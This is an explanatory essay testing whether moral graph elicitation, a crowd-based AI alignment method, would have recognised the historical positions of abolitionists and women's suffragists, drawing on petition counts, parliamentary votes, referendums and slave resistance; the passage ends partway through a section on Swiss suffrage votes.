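# Historical moral minorities as a test of crowd judgements of wisdom

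## What is the historical test, and what does it test?

Some proposals for aligning AI, which means making AI systems act on values that people would endorse, take those values from the judgements of a large group. The historical test is to suppose that such a method had been used in an earlier century and ask whether the result would have favoured the position of a historical moral minority. This is a group whose moral position few of its contemporaries shared and most people now hold. The clearest candidates are the early supporters of abolishing slavery and of votes for women.

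Suppose that in 1780 a researcher tells a representative sample of free adults in the United States about a slaveholder who prides himself on being a kind master. He makes sure that the people he holds have enough to eat, rest when they are ill and are never whipped. Over some years he comes to believe that the wellbeing he wanted for them is impossible while he owns them, so he frees them. The researcher asks the sample whether he has become wiser. If most say yes, the method ranks freeing people above treating them kindly in bondage. If most say no, an AI system built on those answers would have no basis for advising the next slaveholder to do more than treat people kindly.

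The researcher is asking for a wisdom rating, which is a person's judgement of whether one value is wiser than another in a given situation. This can differ from which value the person prefers. A slaveholder, for example, might admit that the man in the story has grown wiser but have no intention of following him. A wisdom rating can also differ from majority opinion, which is what more than half of a stated group says when asked, without further argument or reflection. Both can differ from reflective endorsement, which is what a person accepts after considering reasons, testimony and alternatives. Much of the disagreement about the test is over which of these a past crowd would have given.

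### The argument in premises

Written out, the objection runs as follows.

1. The method follows its raters' judgements: it ranks highest whatever enough of them call wiser.
2. Raters in an earlier century would have judged abolition, or votes for women, unwise.
3. Those judgements were wrong.
4. So the method can present a serious moral error as wisdom, and it can do so today.

The premises establish only a past failure. Extending the argument to the present requires assuming that today's raters have no special protection against the kind of mistake their predecessors made, which is easy to leave unstated. Even with that assumption, the conclusion is only that the method can fail, with no estimate of how often. The stakes would be higher if an AI system then helped to keep its raters' errors in place. This danger is called value lock-in, in which one period's values become fixed and later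 correction becomes hard or impossible.

Whether premise 1 is true depends on how a method turns answers into a ranking. Moral graph elicitation is a natural target for the test because it explicitly asks people who has become wiser. The fullest account of it is *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) by Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, who developed the method at the Meaning Alignment Institute, a research organisation, with support from OpenAI.

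### From an interview to a moral graph

The procedure starts with a scenario, a message to a chatbot where it is unclear how the chatbot should respond. In one scenario from the 2023 trial, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what she should do. In a 1780 version, a slaveholder might ask what he owes the people he enslaves. The participant then says what the chatbot ought to consider in its reply.

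People tend to respond with slogans, rules or goals, so an interviewing chatbot (GPT-4, in the trial) asks follow-up questions. It may ask what good thing a rule is meant to protect, when the participant last lived by the value, or whom the participant admires for living by it. These questions are meant to find out what the person pays attention to when choosing. The chatbot is also meant to leave out instrumental criteria. Klingefjord and colleagues give the example of picking a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend. Whether the restaurant is open is an instrumental criterion, but whether it allows the intimacy you want touches something you care about for its own sake.

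The chatbot uses the answers to draft a values card, a short description of one value that lists what a person who holds it attends to when making a choice. For example, the card "Igniting Curiosity" lists moments when someone's eyes light up with interest and opportunities to guide them towards their passions. The participant can ask for changes. Software then merges cards that describe the same value. In the trial, 97% of participants arrived at a card, and 95% felt that the merged version represented them well.

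The interview can change a view considerably before it is recorded on a card. One participant began by calling abortion murder and ended with a card titled "Religious Adherence", which asks the chatbot to help users keep to their religious beliefs. The participant accepted the card only for fellow Christians, objecting that encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate the participant's own. The chatbot recorded the value without including that limit in the card's text. A defender of slavery in 1780 might likewise end up with a card about order or care for dependants that omits the defence of ownership.

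Next, a language model groups values that could plausibly be wiser and less wise versions of each other, and writes a story about a person who moves from one to the other. To write the story, it answers three questions: what both values were really about, what the person came to understand about the first, and how the things they used to pay attention to look in light of the second. In one story, a parent who wanted to instil discipline realises that the aim all along was a sense of achievement, and that curiosity serves it better. Participants read three such stories and say whether the person in each became wiser, answering yes, no or not sure.

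If enough raters say yes, the software draws an arrow, called an edge, from the first value to the second and labels it with the context in which they judged the second wiser. The cards and edges together make up the moral graph.

PageRank, the scoring rule Google first used to rank web pages, then determines the winning values. It ranks a value highly when highly ranked values point to it. Each value divides its score equally among its outgoing arrows. In the usual form of the rule, a value's score is (1 − d) plus d times the total it receives through its incoming arrows, where d is typically 0.85. In an invented chain of three values, one arrow leads from treating slaves kindly to letting them buy their freedom, and another leads from that to freeing them outright. Their scores are 0.15, 0.28 and 0.39. The last two values have one incoming arrow each, so counting arrows would tie them,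 but outright freedom scores higher because the value pointing to it also has a value pointing to it.

So a value can rank well above its direct support, as the designers intended. In the Meaning Alignment Institute's *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning*, which Edelman and Klingefjord published in August 2023, a participant who rates Betty's value above her own also lends weight to any value Betty rates higher still. The designers propose an adjustable setting for how far to follow such chains, and hope for a model wiser than most users would vote for. But PageRank can only follow arrows that exist, so it can't raise freedom's rank if the raters of 1780 refuse to draw an arrow to it.

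### What "wiser" means, and why the designers reject a vote

Klingefjord and colleagues define wisdom relative to a person and a context. A person considers value A wiser than value B in a context if, once they have learned to choose by A, they no longer need to choose by B there. This might be because A clarified what was really important about B, or because it balanced B adequately with other important values. The August 2023 post calls the wiser value "more comprehensive", which is much the same idea.

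On this definition, the man who frees his slaves has become wiser if freeing them takes care of everything worth caring about in being a kind master. The definition excludes "shifts in focus", where someone decides that a different good matters. In the parenting scenario, participants found that curiosity improved on discipline, but they ranked neither curiosity nor a healthy family environment above the other, because the two serve different goods. A slaveholding rater in 1780 could therefore honestly withhold the arrow by saying that the man in the story has stopped caring about being a good master and started caring about liberty, a different good.

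Klingefjord and colleagues give two reasons not to let people vote for the values they favour. First, values depend on circumstances, and a vote discards the knowledge of which value suits a city or a small town, a single person or a family of twelve. Second, people's values improve over time, as they meet new situations and notice what they had overlooked. Taking the average or most popular value would cut off that learning and select "the fat middle of wisdom, rather than the forward edge". They compare the choice to filling an unusual job. One could ask everyone in the world to vote for a candidate, or ask everyone for the best person they know and then follow the referrals.

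That second reason matters for the historical test because an early abolitionist is about as clear an example of the forward edge as history offers. The designers built the method to find such people's values, and the test checks whether it would have found them.

### The 2023 trial

The trial recruited 500 Americans through Prolific, a platform that supplies research participants, and matched them to the population by age, sex and political affiliation. The three scenarios were the abortion question, a parent whose ten-year-old refuses to do his homework, and a request to describe the weapons that rioters used at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. The median participant finished in 15 minutes. The resulting graph had 85 values, 100 edges and only one small cycle, which is a loop of arrows that leads back to its starting point.

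The most quoted figure is 89%, the share of cases in which participants said their value had ended up in a fair position. The researchers had shown each participant their own value beside two neighbours, one that other participants had rated wiser and one rated less wise. Summaries stretch this result a little. The paper's abstract reports that 89% of participants thought the final graph was fair, and *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) reports that 89% found both the process and the output fair.

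Participants' contentment with the graph is good evidence that people will accept being outranked, but weak evidence that the ranking is right. A sample of free adults in 1780 could have been just as content with a graph that had no place for emancipation, and it would have excluded enslaved people, who had the most reason to complain.

The agreement in the trial was also about a fairly mild question, how a chatbot should give advice. Republicans and Democrats often submitted different values and then agreed that a third was wiser, but they still disagreed about abortion itself. Under one winning value in the abortion scenario, the chatbot should attend to the girl's conscience and her personal relationship with her faith. A crowd in 1780 might similarly have agreed that an adviser should help a troubled slaveholder consult his conscience, and still not have opposed slavery.

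### How many raters make an arrow

The published accounts differ on how much agreement an edge needs. In the 2024 paper, Klingefjord and colleagues create an edge when a majority of participants agree that one value is wiser than the other in the given context. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*, the October 2023 report on the same trial, sets two stricter conditions. The researchers discard an edge if a substantial minority thinks it should point the other way, or if the answers are too scattered. They measure scatter by entropy, which is zero when everyone answers alike and highest when all the possible answers are equally common. The report lists four possible answers (an increase in wisdom, a decrease, an unrelated or parallel concern, and unsure), while the paper lists three. The report leaves the exact thresholds to the project's code.

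In the trial the difference hardly mattered. Of 71 candidate edges with enough answers to consider, the researchers dropped two because raters disagreed about the direction. (The October report does not reconcile its 71 candidates with the 100 edges in the later paper.)

The choice of rule could matter a good deal for a historical crowd. If 55% of raters think the kind master grew wiser by freeing his slaves and 45% think he grew more foolish, the majority rule draws an arrow towards abolition, while the stricter rule draws none until the opposition has shrunk. If the split were reversed, and raters were shown a man who gives up on emancipation and settles for kindness, the majority rule could add the crowd's error to the graph, while the stricter rule would draw no arrow. The stricter rule therefore protects a large minority from an arrow against its view but delays an arrow in its favour.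 A minority of 5% gets no arrow in its favour under either rule, and the stricter rule would not prevent an arrow against it.

A missing arrow from kind mastery to freedom could distort the ranking. Kind mastery would presumably still receive arrows from harsher ways of treating slaves, so PageRank could put it at the top.

A majority of the raters in the trial may not reflect a majority of the crowd, for two reasons. First, each edge had few raters. Three stories for each of 500 people yield at most 1,500 answers, or about 15 for each of the 100 edges, and fewer if one counts the candidates that failed. If 40% of a crowd would say yes, a random draw of 15 people produces a majority for yes about one time in five; if 20% would, about four times in a thousand. Second, the draw was not random, because the software showed participants the stories closest in theme to their own value. In 1780,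 the story of the kind master might well have gone first to people whose own cards concerned running a household with slaves.

Later work does not appear to have changed the rule. The main text of *Full-Stack Alignment* restates the method, including the question about who becomes wiser, and adds no new condition for an edge. In *Wise AI*, a funding proposal for a follow-up to the trial, Klingefjord planned to generate synthetic data and train an open model on it, but proposed no new rule. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Research Applications*, a list of projects, describes a large synthetic moral graph as work in progress.

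### Which premise each reply denies

A defender of moral graphs can dispute premise 1, that the method follows its raters, because the interview is supposed to stop bad doctrines before anyone rates them. The August 2023 post gives "white supremacy" as an example of something that does not count as a value, and has the interviewer look for the motive behind it, such as protecting one's community. On this view, the graph contains only decent values, whatever the crowd believes. But the crowd still ranks those values. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Our Tech* says that the graph shows which values "the community thinks are wisest", and that it makes models wise or moral "according to the community". Premise 1 therefore holds in a narrower form. Moral graph elicitation is still popularity-sensitive, meaning that its result changes with how many people hold a view, but the views that count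 are wisdom ratings.

Fewer people dispute premise 3, that the past judgements were wrong. A relativist could say that each age is right by its own standards, and the definition of "wiser" seems at first to allow this, since it sets no standard beyond what a person would recognise as a gain. The designers do not take this view. Edelman and colleagues use the change from accepting slavery to rejecting it as their example of moral progress based on general principles, and they criticise preference-based models because these cannot distinguish it from an arbitrary shift in taste.

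Others accept all three premises but resist applying the conclusion to the present. They may say that today's samples include people whom earlier ones excluded, or that the test's causes were chosen with hindsight. The designers could also reply that the method is unsuited to questions where one group must lose for another to win. If slavery was such a question, the premises still hold, but the test does not count against the method. Still, Klingefjord and colleagues concede something close to the conclusion when they list among the method's limits that it cannot go beyond "the extent of human moral progress and wisdom".

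That leaves premise 2, where the defenders have the most to gain. They can argue that past raters, given a story with its reasons spelled out, would have called the man wiser even while they opposed abolition as a policy. The August 2023 post makes a similar prediction, without claiming certainty, that others will recognise minority values as more comprehensive because minorities know things about their own situation that others have never had to learn.

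The stories make the claim hard to check. GPT-4 wrote the ones used in the trial, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how far a convincing story can sway a rater. A modern model writing for a 1780 crowd would also write modern morality into the stories. A history language model, which is trained only on texts written before a chosen date, might write fairer ones. Researchers would also need to test stories in which the change of heart goes the other way, because if a crowd approves of any well-told change of heart, its approval is not evidence about slavery. Nobody appears to have published such a test on a moral graph.

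Without it, premise 2 rests on the historical record, where it matters how many people already sympathized with a cause. A cause with the sympathy of 40% of a crowd could win an arrow by luck or through a good story, while a cause with 5% would need the story to change a great many minds.

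## How much support did abolition have, and from whom?

Nobody polled the public about slavery in the eighteenth century, so historians infer opinion from what people did, such as signing a petition, giving up sugar, joining a mob or running away. Each act is evidence about a different group of people. Abolition was a minority view in the House of Commons in 1791, and among white Americans for decades after that. It was probably the majority view among the men of some English towns by the early 1790s, and almost certainly always the majority view among enslaved people.

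The word "abolition" also covers two demands. The first British campaign was to end the slave trade, the shipping of captives from Africa to the colonies. Campaigners found it harder to win support for the other demand, freeing the people already held there.

### Disliking slavery before 1787

Before 1787 many people in Britain disliked slavery, but hardly anyone organised against it. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, an interview with the magazine *Asterisk*, the historian Christopher Leslie Brown describes a wide gap between holding a moral view and acting on it. He says almost every ethical tradition had called slavery unnatural in some way, yet people still accepted it as how the world works. He compares this to eating meat today. In the 1770s American patriots blamed British merchants for slavery, while Britons blamed American planters. Very little changed as a result, though Brown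 thinks both sides had guilty consciences, since nobody assigns blame for something they consider innocent.

In an interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Brown says that before the eighteenth century critics attacked particular practices, such as Spain's enslavement of Native Americans, but did not call for an end to slavery everywhere. After Britain lost its American colonies, some of its elite began to wonder whether the slave trade was part of what had gone wrong, but Brown says this was "not the majority opinion by any means".

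The gap Brown describes between disapproving of slavery and acting against it helps defenders of moral graphs. Rating someone's wisdom requires no action, so a Londoner in 1780 who would never have joined a campaign might still have said that a master who freed his slaves had grown wiser. But Brown's evidence comes from people who left writings behind, so we can only guess what a random Londoner would have said.

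### Who signed, and how many

Campaigners founded the Society for Effecting the Abolition of the Slave Trade in London in 1787, and petitions to Parliament soon followed. Miller (2024), in *A Nation of Petitioners*, calls petitions the main way ordinary people took part in politics at a time when few men and no women could vote. Many earlier petitions had concerned the signers' own economic interests, according to ECPPEC, a project on eighteenth-century elections. A petition from Sheffield was of a newer kind because it concerned the treatment of Africans.

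*The mobilisation of public opinion against the slave trade and slavery* (Jones, 1998), a doctoral thesis, gives the fullest account of how the petitions were signed. In 1788 the Commons received about a hundred petitions against the trade, from 93 places. A third of them came from town corporations or local officials, and only about half were open to a town's inhabitants at large. In 1792 there were 519 petitions, and inhabitants could sign more than four-fifths of them. Organisers of the open petitions made signing easy. In 1788 people in Manchester could sign at a newspaper office, a stationer's, a hotel and ten inns, and four years later the town's Methodists lent their communion table for signing. Elsewhere organisers were more selective, and one in Falmouth asked only "creditable" townsmen and inhabitants.

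Historians disagree about whether women signed the petitions. *Ending the Slave Trade* (2010) reports that tens of thousands of "men and women" signed within a year of the campaign's start. Jones says that women could not sign at this stage, and that newspaper appeals for ladies' petitions in 1792 produced none. Jones's account seems more reliable because it is more specific and draws on the London society's minutes. The question can't be settled by checking the signatures, because nearly all the original petitions were lost, either in routine clear-outs or in the fire that burned down Parliament in 1834, as Huzzey explains in *A Microhistory of British Anti-Slavery Petitioning*.

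The loss of the original petitions also makes the best-known figure, 390,000 signatures in 1792, less reliable. The historian Seymour Drescher extrapolated it from signature counts for only 44 of the 519 petitions. His total implies an average of about 750 signatures per petition, which Jones thinks is a little high. Glasgow collected more than 13,000 and Edinburgh more than 9,000, but Shrewsbury collected 300 and Bridgnorth little over 150. An average of 500 would reduce the total to about 260,000. The publisher's description of *Popular Politics and British Anti-Slavery* (Oldfield, 1998) rounds the figure up to 400,000.

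Great Britain had roughly ten million people in 1792. If a quarter of them were adult men, Drescher's figure comes to about one man in six, or one adult in thirteen. The share was much higher in some towns. According to Discovering Bristol's *Legislation in Parliament*, one Manchester petition had 10,639 signatures, more than a fifth of the town's population. If a quarter of Manchester's people were also adult men, most of those men must have signed it, unless many of the signatures came from women, boys or people from outside the town.

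One man in six is closer to a minimum than to an estimate of support, because many sympathisers never saw a petition. Scotland shows this best. In 1788 its petitions came almost entirely from church bodies, and the London society's original list of contacts included only one Scottish name. Early in 1792 the society sent William Dickson on a tour of the country, and that year Scotland produced 185 of the 519 petitions, or 35% according to the National Library of Scotland. Scottish opinion may have changed in those four years, but the more obvious change is that the society had canvassed there.

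There is no comparable count of abolition's opponents. UK Parliament's *Petitioning Parliament* records that planters, merchants and shipowners petitioned to keep the trade, and Dumas (2012), a thesis on the opponents of abolition, describes their committees and propaganda. But in 1792 the West India lobby presented no counter-petitions. Some working people in Liverpool, the chief slaving port, clearly wanted the trade to continue. The notes to *The Breakthrough 1787–92*, a chapter by Drescher, describe journeymen carpenters there discussing in 1792 whether to pull down abolitionists' houses if the trade ended. One of the town's MPs later claimed the backing of ten thousand inhabitants, and a local newspaper printed a letter disputing the claim.

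Petitions are also a poor substitute for a poll in other ways. Signers volunteered, often after a public meeting called by local notables, and refusals were not recorded. Huzzey and Miller conclude, in an article summarised on Durham University's page *Professor Richard Huzzey*, that petitions did not work as a makeshift ballot. Brown adds that people gave up almost nothing by signing. He imagines a canvasser in Nottingham asking people whether they are for or against slavery, and people readily agreeing to sign.

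Some people supported abolition strongly enough to give up sugar, which was harder than signing a petition. Thomas Clarkson, the campaign's chief organiser, suggested that as many as 300,000 people in England and Wales stopped buying West Indian sugar in 1791 and 1792. Clarkson wanted the number to be large, so his estimate deserves some suspicion, but Jones reports a grocer who lost a third of his business. Women and others who could not sign petitions could also join the boycott.

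### What the signers asked for

The people who signed the 1792 petitions asked Parliament to end the slave trade. The London society worked hard to keep slavery itself out of the campaign. In 1788 some newspapers had assumed that the campaign also wanted to free the people already enslaved in the colonies, and the society denied this in a public advertisement. Its report said that even a gradual end to slavery "never formed any part of the plan of this society". In 1792 it placed a notice in papers throughout the country to correct the same misunderstanding.

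The difference between opposing the slave trade and opposing slavery matters a good deal for the case of the kind master. One argument against the trade was that planters who could no longer buy new captives would have to look after the ones they had. Sheffield's petition of 1792 said that abolition, and the "milder treatment" it would bring, was the best way to prevent slave revolts. Someone could sign that and believe that the colonies needed kind masters. The 390,000 signatures are therefore good evidence that many people would have judged it wiser to give up slave trading, but much weaker evidence that they would have judged it wiser to free slaves.

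The same problem is worse for the larger total of 1814. About 750,000 people signed that summer, far more than in 1792 and perhaps a quarter of all men if only men signed. But Britain had already ended its own trade, and the petitioners were asking the government to stop France from reviving the French one. That required much less of anyone in Britain than the demands of 1792 had, and Huzzey points out that even slave-owners in the Caribbean could support it.

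The first petitions about slavery itself, in the 1820s, were cautious. Huzzey follows the port of Plymouth, where a meeting in 1823 asked for gradual abolition and the organisers of a meeting in 1826 called for the "mitigation" of slavery. He thinks they chose mild wording to attract the widest support. By 1833 the demand was emancipation, and chapels were doing much of the organising. A July 1833 article in the *Monthly Repository* put the average anti-slavery petition at 263 signatures, not far above the 212 it gave for a typical petition from a Dissenting congregation (Protestants outside the Church of England). One exceptional petition had between 50,000 and 100,000. Official records don't help with most of this history because, according to *The Politics of Petitioning*, a Commons committee recorded and classified every public petition only after 1833, the year Parliament voted to end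 slavery in most of the empire.

### The same question in Parliament

Members of Parliament were less supportive of abolition than the petitioners. In 1791 they rejected a bill to abolish the trade by 163 votes to 88, with about 35% of those voting in favour, according to It Wisnae Us' *The Campaign to Abolish the Slave Trade*. On 2 April 1792, after receiving the petitions, they considered a motion for immediate abolition from William Wilberforce, the campaign's leader in the Commons. Mullen (2021), in *Henry Dundas*, describes how Dundas, the home secretary, added the word "gradually". The amended motion passed the Commons, but the House of Lords postponed it. Jones says that MPs had accepted that the trade was cruel and unjust, and then allowed it to continue for an unspecified time.

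That vote shows why it is hard to infer wisdom ratings from parliamentary votes. Most members in 1792 might well have called a merchant wiser for leaving the slave trade, even though they were not prepared to make merchants leave it.

Parliament abolished the trade in 1807 by a large majority, but Brown does not attribute this to a matching change in what members believed. William Pitt, the prime minister, died in 1806, and the next ministry happened to include several politicians who had long favoured abolition. It lasted about a year, and abolition was one of the few things its members could agree on. Petitioning also did not return to the scale of 1792. UK Parliament's *Key dates* lists a Manchester petition in 1806 with just over 2,000 names, a fifth of the number the town had collected before.

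Emancipation in 1833 followed a similar pattern. The Reform Act of 1832 widened the vote for reasons unrelated to slavery, and the new House was far more open to the abolitionists. Parliament also paid slave owners for the people they had to free. Brown attributes the payment to wealthy Britons' respect for property of every kind. A member could think slavery horrible and still fear that confiscating one kind of property might put other kinds at risk.

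### The United States

British figures are a bad guide to how free Americans would have answered the 1780 survey imagined in the first section of this history. Britons had few slaves living among them. After the Somerset case of 1772, in which a court ruled that a slaveholder could not ship a slave out of England by force, many believed that English law did not allow slavery at all. Brown remarks that it is very easy to oppose something that involves nobody you know. Many Americans knew slaveholders or owned slaves themselves.

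Parts of the North acted against slavery early. Pennsylvania passed a gradual abolition law in 1780. But the United States had no equivalent of the British petitions against the slave trade. Congress banned the import of slaves in 1807 with so little public agitation that one historian, cited in *Ending the Slave Trade*, called it the "Quiet Abolition".

When an organised movement did appear, it met a hostile public. In 1837 a mob in Alton, Illinois, killed Elijah Lovejoy, an abolitionist newspaper editor. From 1836 to 1844 the House of Representatives kept a "gag rule", under which it set aside petitions about slavery without discussing them. The Liberty Party, which abolitionists founded, ran James Birney for president in 1840 and 1844, and he carried no state either time. Elections understate a small party's support, since many sympathisers won't vote for a candidate who is bound to lose,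 but nothing here suggests support like that in Manchester.

Counting everyone who voted for Abraham Lincoln in 1860 as an abolitionist would overstate support for abolition. His platform opposed the spread of slavery into the western territories but left it alone in the states where it already existed. A farmer in Ohio could vote for Lincoln because he wanted new land kept for free workers, because he thought slavery a sin, or both. Historians can infer from the farmer's vote that he wanted slavery contained, but not whether he wanted the slaves of South Carolina freed. Many Republican voters did not expect that to happen.

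Premise 2 therefore looks fairly strong for free Americans as a whole well into the nineteenth century, provided that people would have rated wisdom according to their politics. For Britons, it looks weak on the slave trade by 1792 and uncertain on slavery.

### The people nobody asked

All these crowds left out nearly everyone who was enslaved. Drescher (2009), in *Abolitionism without Revolution*, cites an estimate from 1814 that the British Empire held 1.15 million slaves. That was about three for every two of the 750,000 people who signed petitions against the French slave trade that year. In Jamaica and in French Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, enslaved people far outnumbered everyone else. By the Civil War they were also a majority in South Carolina, though a minority in the United States as a whole. Where enslaved people were the majority, abolition was a minority view only if their views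 are excluded.

Nobody surveyed enslaved people either, but the enormous risks they took to resist slavery are better evidence of what they wanted than a signature. Brown describes how enslaved people across the Americas ran away, sometimes killed the families that held them, and set up free communities in the backcountry. The punishments for disobedience included cutting off an ear or an arm. He says it is remarkable that any revolts took place under such penalties, and that their rarity is no sign of consent.

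Others argued their case in writing. In Massachusetts in the 1770s, enslaved men petitioned the legislature for their freedom. Olaudah Equiano, who had bought his way out of slavery, published his autobiography in London in 1789, the year Wilberforce first argued for abolition in the Commons.

The largest revolt began in Saint-Domingue in August 1791, and the rebels went on to destroy slavery in what may have been the richest slave colony in the world. The revolt was the clearest statement enslaved people ever made of their own opinion, but the British public saw it as a security problem. The news embarrassed British abolitionists. According to Jones, Wilberforce had to postpone his motion, and supporters again confused ending the trade with freeing the slaves. Clarkson quickly wrote a pamphlet arguing that ending the trade was the way to stop the revolt from spreading to British islands.

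Plenty of people in history escaped slavery without condemning it for others, so running away doesn't prove that someone opposed slavery on principle. It is stronger evidence in the case of the kind master. An enslaved woman who fled a mild owner knew what kind treatment was worth, and she still risked her life for freedom. It is hard to imagine her telling a researcher that an owner who freed his slaves had become less wise.

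Abolitionists were poor proxies for enslaved people. Brown says that none of the British campaigners really asked enslaved people what they wanted. Nearly all of them expected former slaves to go on working much as before, and most took African inferiority for granted. Adding more abolitionists to a sample of free Britons would have increased its opposition to slavery without representing the aims of enslaved people.

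### Would British opinion have turned anyway?

Historians still disagree about why British opinion turned when it did. This affects how far we can trust a guess about a crowd in 1780, because the guess depends on what motivated people.

The best-known economic explanation is Eric Williams's, in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944). Williams argued that profits from slavery helped pay for Britain's Industrial Revolution, and that the new industrialists turned against the slave colonies once these stopped being useful. He was attacking an older, more flattering account in which Britain ended slavery out of love of liberty. If he was right, moral opinion mostly followed economic interests, so a researcher could predict a past crowd's answers from those interests, and a well-written story about a kind master would have made little difference to them.

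The main reply is that the slave system was not in decline. According to the New York Review of Books, Drescher argued in a 1977 book that British slavery had not lost value before 1807, using overseas trade statistics, a measure Williams had also relied on. Drescher and David Eltis, another economic historian, have both continued to make this argument. Brown reports that most specialists now reject the simplest version of Williams's thesis. He also knows of no slaveholding society in the Americas that gave up slavery because it had become unprofitable.

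People outside the profession still make cruder versions of the argument. *Value evolution*, an online essay about whether an AI could work out what people would value on reflection, claims that Americans turned against slavery once farm machinery made it uneconomic. A commenter replied that machines did not take over cotton picking until the mid-twentieth century.

Economics is still part of the explanation. Brown accepts that slavery had become less profitable in some colonies, such as Barbados, and that abolition in 1807 had strategic advantages. He also thinks historians should re-examine why industrialisation and abolition happened at around the same time. But given the reply to Williams, we can't simply assume that people would have condemned slavery as soon as, and only when, it stopped being profitable.

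Brown's explanation of British abolitionism in *Moral Capital* (2006) starts with the American Revolution. The quarrel with the colonies made slavery a useful accusation against the other side, and defeat left Britons anxious about the character of their empire. Opposing the slave trade then became a way for people, towns and the nation to show their virtue. Different groups took up the cause for different reasons, including the Quakers, who had already turned against slaveholding among their own members. Brown thinks that none of this was inevitable, and that slavery could have lasted well into the twentieth century.

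He has described the likelihood of abolition in different ways. He told 80,000 Hours that the changes of the nineteenth century were "very unlikely". In the *Asterisk* interview he denies that today's worldwide consensus against slavery was inevitable, but adds that he is not calling it unlikely or highly contingent. The two remarks are consistent if the unlikely step was the first one. He says the surprising thing was that a movement arose at all, and that once it existed, some law against the trade or against slavery became far more likely. He also admits that nobody can prove or disprove a claim of this kind.

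Drescher puts more weight on the public. He argues that Britain changed course mainly through long public deliberation, rather than because of the loss of the American colonies or the later threats to the Caribbean islands. This conflicts with Brown less than it seems to, since Brown explains how the movement began and Drescher describes the path of policy over two generations. Drescher and John Oldfield do disagree about who drew in the signers. Jones describes Drescher as crediting Manchester's radicals with pulling a cautious London lobby into popular politics, while Oldfield gives the London committee much more of the credit. Jones thinks Oldfield exaggerates London's control, and stresses the friendships and business ties that linked campaigners in different towns.

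A survey in 1780 might have found opposition to the trade if the petitions released feeling that already existed, but it would have found little if the campaign created that feeling. The Scottish figures fit either account, since Dickson brought the petitions and the arguments together. The speed of the change is better evidence. Perhaps one man in six had signed within five years of the society's founding, which would be surprising if most people had begun with a settled belief that the trade was right. Most likely, many people in Britain in 1780 felt a shallow unease about the trade that few had ever had to put into words. Raters in that state might have called the man who freed his slaves wiser, but their answers would also have depended heavily on how the story was told.

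If Brown is right about the role of chance, a reconstruction of opinion in one place and year is also weak evidence about opinion in another. British people sampled in 1770, before the break with America, might have answered differently from those sampled in 1785, and neither sample would represent Virginians.

The table puts the main measures side by side.

| Place | Date | Crowd | Measure | Result |
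|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1788 | Town corporations and inhabitants, probably all men | Petitions against the slave trade | About 100, from 93 places |
| Britain | 1791 | Members of the Commons | Vote on a bill to abolish the trade | Rejected, 163 to 88 |
| Saint-Domingue | From 1791 | Enslaved people | Revolt | Ended slavery in the colony |
| England and Wales | 1791–92 | Households, including women | Giving up West Indian sugar | Up to 300,000 people, by Clarkson's estimate |
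| Britain | 1792 | Mostly town inhabitants, probably all men | Petitions against the slave trade | 519 petitions, with perhaps 390,000 signatures |
| Britain | 1792 | Members of the Commons | Motion for immediate abolition of the trade | Passed only after Dundas added "gradually" |
| Britain | 1807 | Both Houses of Parliament | Act to abolish the trade | Passed |
| Britain | 1814 | Petitioners across the country | Petitions against the French slave trade | About 750,000 signatures |
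| Britain | 1833 | Largely chapel congregations | Petitions against slavery | Average of 263 signatures each |
| United States | 1840 and 1844 | Voters, nearly all white men | Presidential vote for the Liberty Party | No state carried |
| United States | 1860 | Voters, nearly all white men | Presidential vote for Lincoln | Won, on stopping slavery's spread |

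## How much support did votes for women have, and from whom?

Historians know more about past opinion on votes for women than about opinion on slavery, because governments put the question to a vote. The voters were nearly always men, and in most places they rejected women's suffrage the first time. Voters in only some of those places later approved it, as New York's did within two years. Women's own opinions are much less certain, because hardly anyone asked them.

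### How men voted

Thirty American states held 54 votes on giving women the full franchise between 1867 and 1920, and voters approved 15 of the measures, according to Ballotpedia's *State women's suffrage ballot measures*. Support averaged 43%, excluding the votes in Utah and Wyoming, which approved women's suffrage as part of new state constitutions. The table gives some of the results, along with two from Switzerland, where the voters were also all men.

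| Place | Year | For | Against | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kansas | 1867 | 9,070 | 19,857 | 31% |
| Colorado | 1877 | 6,612 | 14,053 | 32% |
| Colorado | 1893 | 35,798 | 29,551 | 55% |
| New York | 1915 | 553,348 | 748,332 | 43% |
| New York | 1917 | 703,129 | 600,776 | 54% |
| Switzerland | 1959 | 323,727 | 654,939 | 33% |
| Switzerland | 1971 | 621,109 | 323,882 | 66% |

The lowest support among men in any of these state votes was 22%, in Nebraska in 1871, which is still far more than one person in twenty. Support was presumably lower in the 1840s, when the American movement began to organise, but nobody held a referendum then.

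The 15 wins out of 54 are a poor measure of national opinion, partly because Oregon and South Dakota voted six times each and make up more than a fifth of the total. Each state's first vote is more informative, and 24 of the 30 states voted no the first time. The early votes also came from an odd selection of places. Infoplease's *Women's Suffrage* counts 17 referendums over one period of forty years, and all but three were west of the Mississippi, although the strongest suffrage organisations were in the East. When Massachusetts, New Jersey, New York and Pennsylvania finally voted in 1915, all four said no. Some legislatures may nonetheless have been blocking votes that women might have won, as suffragists suspected.

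Two results from the same state don't necessarily show that people changed their minds. Support in Colorado rose from 32% in 1877 to 55% in 1893, but more than three times as many men voted the second time, so most of those who voted for women's suffrage in 1893 had not voted against it in 1877.

A referendum also measures majority opinion about a law, which may differ from a wisdom rating. Bernbaum (1916), in *Anti-Suffrage Essays*, gave three main reasons for the 1915 defeat in Massachusetts. He thought nine women in ten did not want to vote, indifferent voters would produce bad government, and the suffragists' behaviour had disgusted people. According to Ms. Magazine, saloon owners and many of their customers in the big cities worried that women would vote to ban alcohol. A man could vote no for any of these reasons and still think a father in a story had grown wiser by taking his daughters'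 political opinions seriously.

### The same question in different places

Switzerland shows how much the choice of crowd can matter. In 1959, 66.9% of the men who voted rejected women's suffrage in federal elections, and only three cantons were in favour. In 1971, 65.7% approved it, according to the Library of Congress's *50 Years of Women's Suffrage in Switzerland* (2021). About 324,000 men were on the losing side each time (*1959 Swiss referendums*; *1971 Swiss women's suffrage referendum*). Turnout fell from 67% to 58%, and after twelve years many of the voters were different people.

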